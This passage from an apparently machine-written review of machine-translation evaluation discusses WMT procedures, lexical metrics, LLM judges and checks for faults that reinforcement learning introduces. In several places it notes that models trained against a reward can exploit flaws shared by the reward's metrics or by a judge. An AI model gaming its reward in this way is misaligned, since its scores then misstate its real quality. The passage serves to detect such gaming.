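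AutoRank scores also determined which systems the raters saw, usually about 18 per language pair, so a good system that the metrics underrated might never have reached the raters. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system in the 2026 competition, with no preselection by automatic metrics. The WMT (2026) plan allows an exception for obviously bad entries and introduces contrastive evaluation, in which raters judge competing translations side by side.

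### Is a fall in spBLEU a warning?

MiLMMT-46 lost 1.2 spBLEU points but gained consistently on learned metrics. Han and colleagues consider the gains more informative, because spBLEU can penalise valid alternative wording. Liu and colleagues instead used spBLEU to tune WALAR, because they distrust learned metrics for models trained against MetricX and for languages with little training data.

Han and colleagues are right about wording, and the Tower results support them. chrF, also a lexical metric, was far worse than any learned metric at ranking the affected system, and worse still when the competing systems were strong. Their argument from consistent gains is much weaker, because the gains are on the reward's own metrics, which would rise together whether the model had improved or had exploited a fault they share.

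The case for spBLEU in poorly resourced languages is harder to judge, but the 2025 competition offers a small test. The organisers considered the learned metrics unproven for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, so they ranked systems for those languages by chrF++ alone. This worked well for Bhojpuri, where the rank correlation with human scores was about 0.83. Among the 18 machine systems that people rated, chrF++ placed Shy-hunyuan-MT second to last, and the raters placed it last, with 1.7 out of 100.

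For Maasai, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while the raters put it sixth and Gemini first. But even Gemini scored only 9.8, and the raters hardly agreed with one another, so the Maasai results are poor evidence either way.

Lexical metrics are therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to rank good systems. A fall of several points, like the one in MiLMMT before averaging, is a reason to read the translations and find out what changed. A difference of one point is too small to decide between two models. By that standard, the final MiLMMT model's loss is no cause for concern, and a gain of 0.16 spBLEU points is weak evidence for WALAR's choice of an alignment weight of 20 over 15.

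Overlap with a reference also depends on how the reference was made. WMT (2026) states that any references for its 2026 metrics task will be machine translations, either edited by people or selected and reviewed automatically. A system may overlap heavily with such a reference partly because it resembles the system that produced the original machine translation.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read instructions, so a researcher can tell it which language the output should be in. It can also catch errors that trained metrics miss. For English to Czech, Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score of all the systems, but both judges rated it far below Gemini, as did the human raters:

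| System | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 0.606 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

The judges ranked all four systems in the same order as the human score, while xCOMET and COMETKiwi ranked Laniqo above Gemini and Claude. This comparison covers only one language pair, for which the organisers list a single annotator.

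For Egyptian Arabic, telling the LLM judge the target language was not enough to make its scores agree with human ratings. Command A gave its highest score, 80.0, to Algharb, which human raters gave 3.2. GPT-4.1 was a better judge, giving Algharb 73.9 and its own translations 84.1. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which LLM judges favour text from their own model family. But the human raters also preferred GPT-4.1's translations, so one can't tell from the scores alone whether GPT-4.1 was biased or correct.

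Judges can also be weak in particular languages. Command A, whose developers did not optimise it for Icelandic, scored the Icelandic reference translations 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human raters gave these translations 87.5, almost ten points more than they gave the best machine system.

Optimising against an LLM judge also causes interference. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an LLM trained as a judge, to choose among Tower's Chinese-to-English translations. The average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Some WMT competitors now train on GEMBA scores, so GEMBA is no longer an independent measure of their systems.

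A judge is most useful when its model family had no part in the reward, the training data or the translation model. Gemini 3 Flash, which Liu and colleagues used to evaluate WALAR, mostly meets this condition. It did not supply the reward, and the model it judged, LLaMAX, is not Google's. However, MetricX is also a Google model, so Gemini and MetricX may favor some of the same translations.

### Checks for the known faults

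No single score exposes every fault that reinforcement learning has produced in translation models, but most of the faults have a cheap test.

| Fault | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the wrong language | Share of outputs that a detector assigns to the requested language | Dialects, mixed languages and close relatives |
| Copying the source | Word sequences shared with the source | Paraphrases in the source language |
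| Added, missing or repeated text | Length of each output divided by the length of its reference | An invented clause that replaces an omitted one |
| The same text for every source, or a large shift in wording | A lexical metric | Whether the new wording is good |
| Errors that the reward overlooks | A metric or judge from another family | Errors common to both families |
| Fluent mistranslations and overly literal idioms | Blind human comparison | Rare errors, if the sample is small |

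The language check should use a different detector from the one in the reward, and a person should review the outputs it flags. In the 2025 competition, the organisers' detector flagged 13 systems' translations into Latin-script Serbian, often because it misidentified the text as Croatian or Bosnian. When the organisers converted these outputs to Cyrillic, the detector identified them as Serbian. The warnings for Marathi were more serious because some outputs did contain a good deal of Hindi.

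Averages can hide problems with length and copying, so the distribution matters more. A model that pads half its translations and shortens the other half may still have the right average length. Some copying is legitimate because names and numbers can appear in both languages, so the amount of copied text in the reference translation provides a baseline.

Disagreement between metrics can show which translations to read first. For each metric, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten equal groups. For 24 per cent of the outputs, the metrics' highest and lowest placements were at least six groups apart. They found no simple pattern behind these cases, so one has to read them to learn what went wrong.

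Human comparison remains the strongest check. The raters should not know which system produced a translation, and the comparison should include the model from before training. To show that a particular safeguard helped, the comparison should also include a model trained without it, but the human studies of RAFT+ and WALAR did not include one. If people truly prefer the new model in 60 per cent of untied comparisons, a study needs about 200 such comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

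Raters also need clear instructions. Some raters of Serbian translations in 2025 marked every word as an error when the text was in the wrong alphabet, yet their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. They also left some non-existent words unmarked. An expert's review of 40 documents suggested that the official scores were too low for two systems because they used Latin script, and too high for two others. Gemini ranked above the human translation in both the official scores and the expert's review.
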